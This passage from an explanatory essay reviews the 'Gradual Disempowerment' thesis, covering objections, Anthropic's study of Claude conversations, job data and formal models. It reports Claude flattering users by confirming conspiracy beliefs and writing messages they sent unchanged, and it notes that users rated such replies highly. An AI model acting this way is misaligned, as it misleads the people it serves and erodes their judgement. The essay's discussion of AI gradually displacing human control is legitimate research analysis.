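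*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) finds this pattern in a mathematical game. Players can do a piece of work themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but its output gets worse as more people use it, because models then train on other models' output. Individuals can therefore save effort while making society worse off. The game is about the quality of work, so it doesn't show that people would lose power in the same way.

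Greenblatt agrees that such a trap is possible in principle but doesn't find it plausible that it would cost people most of their power. Greenblatt also doesn't think the paper shows that it would. The usual way out of such traps is an agreement, and loyal advisers might be very good at negotiating one. They could propose that humans keep making the decision at all 100 organisations, with penalties for cheating. This works only if the organisations recognise the loss while they still have enough influence to enforce the agreement, including against organisations in other countries.

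### What owners and voters would still control

Wiblin objected in the interview with Duvenaud that if people own all the AI, they also own what it earns, so they aren't becoming poorer as a group. Another reader of the paper made the same point about shareholders and asked for a concrete story of how power would end up with AI rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. A co-author replied that they had little idea what the companies they held shares in were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. The reader agreed but pointed out that companies still mostly do what benefits their shareholders.

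The reader's argument is stronger for today's companies. Shareholders don't follow the details, but they can sell, sue or replace the board, and the law supports them. The paper's defenders have to explain why the courts and officials who enforce property rights would stop serving owners. Their best answer is that those institutions will also run on AI and depend on it to understand what is going on. Owners would then have formal authority but little else, like a manager who approves every memo from a trusted adviser.

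Kings are an example of formal rulers who lost real power, and Britain still has a king in this position. One participant in the forum discussion thought this example counted against the paper. Louis XVI of France defied his assembly and was executed, and British kings then gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what could happen. In this view, kings lost power because of the threat of revolution, so their history looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

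Voters have less protection than owners do. Many people own no shares, so they would depend almost entirely on the vote once nobody needed their work. A government can easily honour a vote when it likes the result. When it dislikes the result, people have traditionally relied on strikes, protests and soldiers' reluctance to shoot them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the paper's economic argument unconvincing as stated. It takes more seriously a version in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, which it calls "maybe" plausible. Owners would then get roughly what they asked for, with errors that nobody noticed. This version answers the question about owners better than the paper does, because their AI would serve them slightly badly everywhere. But it drops the claim that people could lose power even if AI does exactly what they want.

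Matthew Barnett, replying to a forum post by Kulveit, asked whether a peaceful decline in human power would even be bad. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost it in the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret that. But aristocrats lost power to other people, who made better use of it for their own benefit. Whether anyone would benefit in the same way from AI gaining power depends partly on whether AI systems have interests of their own. Aristocrats were also still protected by laws that applied to everyone, and people who lost power to AI might not be able to count on that protection.

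### Whether people would put up with it

People might notice that they were losing power and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios because they include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out strikes, political movements, backlash and conflict between countries, which could slow or reverse the process. Jedlička says these scenarios treat technology as if it developed by its own logic while society passively watched.

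Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of losing power to AI could cause a political upheaval long before AI could take over much of the economy. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological one.

In terms of the simple model above, Jedlička is arguing that *r* is well above zero. This is probably right, since people have resisted nearly every large change in how they work. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and its success depends on leverage that automation would remove. A strike by dock workers, for example, is powerful while ships need dock workers. Jedlička's argument is therefore most convincing for the early stages of automation, when people still have jobs and can strike. A violent upheaval could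 also push governments to automate their police and armies sooner.

### Where Kapoor and Narayanan stand

Kapoor and Narayanan list systemic risks that include massive job losses in specific occupations, rising inequality, concentration of power, a weaker free press, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding. They say that if AI is a normal technology, these risks are far more important than the catastrophic ones. In their view, such harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, which amplifies problems that society already has. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, because it brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and socialism eventually arose in response.

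They compare their position with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an overt takeover, for example by a superintelligence that nobody can control. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms that weaken society. As Jedlička summarises it, Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" combines manipulation by AI, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each makes the others worse, until society can no longer absorb a shock and collapses for good.

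Kapoor and Narayanan say that their shift of focus roughly follows this distinction, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, such as hackers, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan are concerned about "the current path of capitalism". They also think such risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that requires no attackers, as in Kapoor and Narayanan's account. They agree with Kasirzadeh that the result could be existential, but in their account it needn't involve a collapse. Production could be higher than ever even if people no longer influenced what it was for.

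The essay doesn't explain in detail why systemic harms would stop short of catastrophe. One possible reason is its forecast that supervising AI will become a growing share of human work, because people with essential jobs keep their leverage. Another is its forecast of slow adoption, which would give unions, courts and voters time to respond. Neither reason would hold if AI could supervise other AI better and more cheaply than people. "AI organizations", large systems of agents that a developer controls and runs alongside ordinary institutions, would bring that situation closer. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against them because such systems would gain autonomy and resources.

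### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether people already give up their judgement to AI. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It counted people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were false, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions went against their values.

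A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could have this effect. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. The table combines their figures with Anthropic's summary of the study.

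| Possible effect on the user | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements that aren't their own | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against their values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The right-hand column includes conversations with only moderate potential, so one of its rates is higher than the rate beside it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates of harm are higher than those measured, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. If there were 100 million conversations a day, the first rate alone would amount to about 76,000 of them.

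About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that conspirators were following them, or wrote whole series of romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

Users asked Claude what to do and accepted the answer. They were rarely tricked into this, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. They also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. This supports a claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that can seem far-fetched, that people may hand over control willingly and like the result. A company that trained its models to please users could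 make the problem worse, though in a test with 360 artificial prompts, Anthropic's training signal neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The researchers can't say why. The cause may be a change in Claude, in who uses it, in what users are willing to tell it, or in who leaves ratings.

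The study provides very little evidence about power in the sense of this dispute. Its definition of empowerment deliberately excludes how much a person can change in the world, so a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered. Someone could also be thoroughly dependent on Claude for romantic advice and still vote, strike and own shares. Sharma and colleagues connect the study to this kind of power by suggesting that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while expressing values that aren't quite the people's own, but they didn't test this. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study isn't an independent check on it.

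### Jobs and wages

If people's power depends partly on their work, labour markets should show early signs of its loss. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether such signs exist. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

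The first two results fit Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will automate junior jobs first. They also fit less dramatic explanations, such as employers delaying hiring until they see what AI can do. Even a clear fall in young people's employment would be weak evidence that people are losing power. Young people in many countries have lived through long periods of high unemployment without losing their political rights, and workers who change jobs keep the leverage that comes with working.

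A fall in workers' total share of national income would be stronger evidence, since that share is closer to a measure of how much the economy needs them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that automation doesn't have to reduce it. In its simulated economy, labour's share is about 40% if few new kinds of work appear and about 60% if many do. Unemployment still reaches 10% to 20% when automation and new work are roughly in balance. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about saving and investment, so they show only what could happen.

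In the same simulation, the state can afford a safety net for the unemployed only if it taxes profits from owning AI. *Token Taxes* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI, along with monitoring people's influence and making democratic institutions faster. Such a tax could keep millions of people out of poverty, but it would also create the state in the example above, which gets its money from AI companies and doesn't need its workers. Giving people a legal right to a share of AI's profits, paid directly to them, would avoid some of this problem, though the state would still have to enforce that right.

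### Formal models of the thesis

No one has yet tested *Gradual Disempowerment* as a whole. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the idea still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. It warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

Figures on how much people use AI don't show whether they are losing power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code aren't necessarily losing power, and may be getting more done than ever. The same limitation applies to the figures for AI-written code at Google and Anthropic. The paper suggests combining usage figures with interviews and other studies of how people use AI.

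*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), one recent model of part of the argument, examines how companies replace people as AI improves. Under some conditions, each company reduces its human share smoothly. Under others, every company is either all human or all machine, and a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human ones at once. Disempowerment could then be hard to see coming, because employment could look healthy until shortly before it collapsed. The model does not cover what the displaced workers could do politically.

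*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills when AI does their work. It adapts mathematics used to describe bacteria that live inside other organisms and lose genes they no longer need, in one case shrinking from about 4,300 genes to 580. In the model, people keep their abilities until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then lose them quickly, but requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves most of their skill. The paper also cites a study in which doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel detected 21% fewer of them when it was taken away.

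The doctors are real evidence that skills can fade within months, but the threshold comes from an analogy with bacteria and may not apply to people. Skill is also different from power, since plenty of powerful people can't do the jobs of those who work for them. Skill matters here because people who want to take a task back from AI have to be able to do it, or know someone who can.
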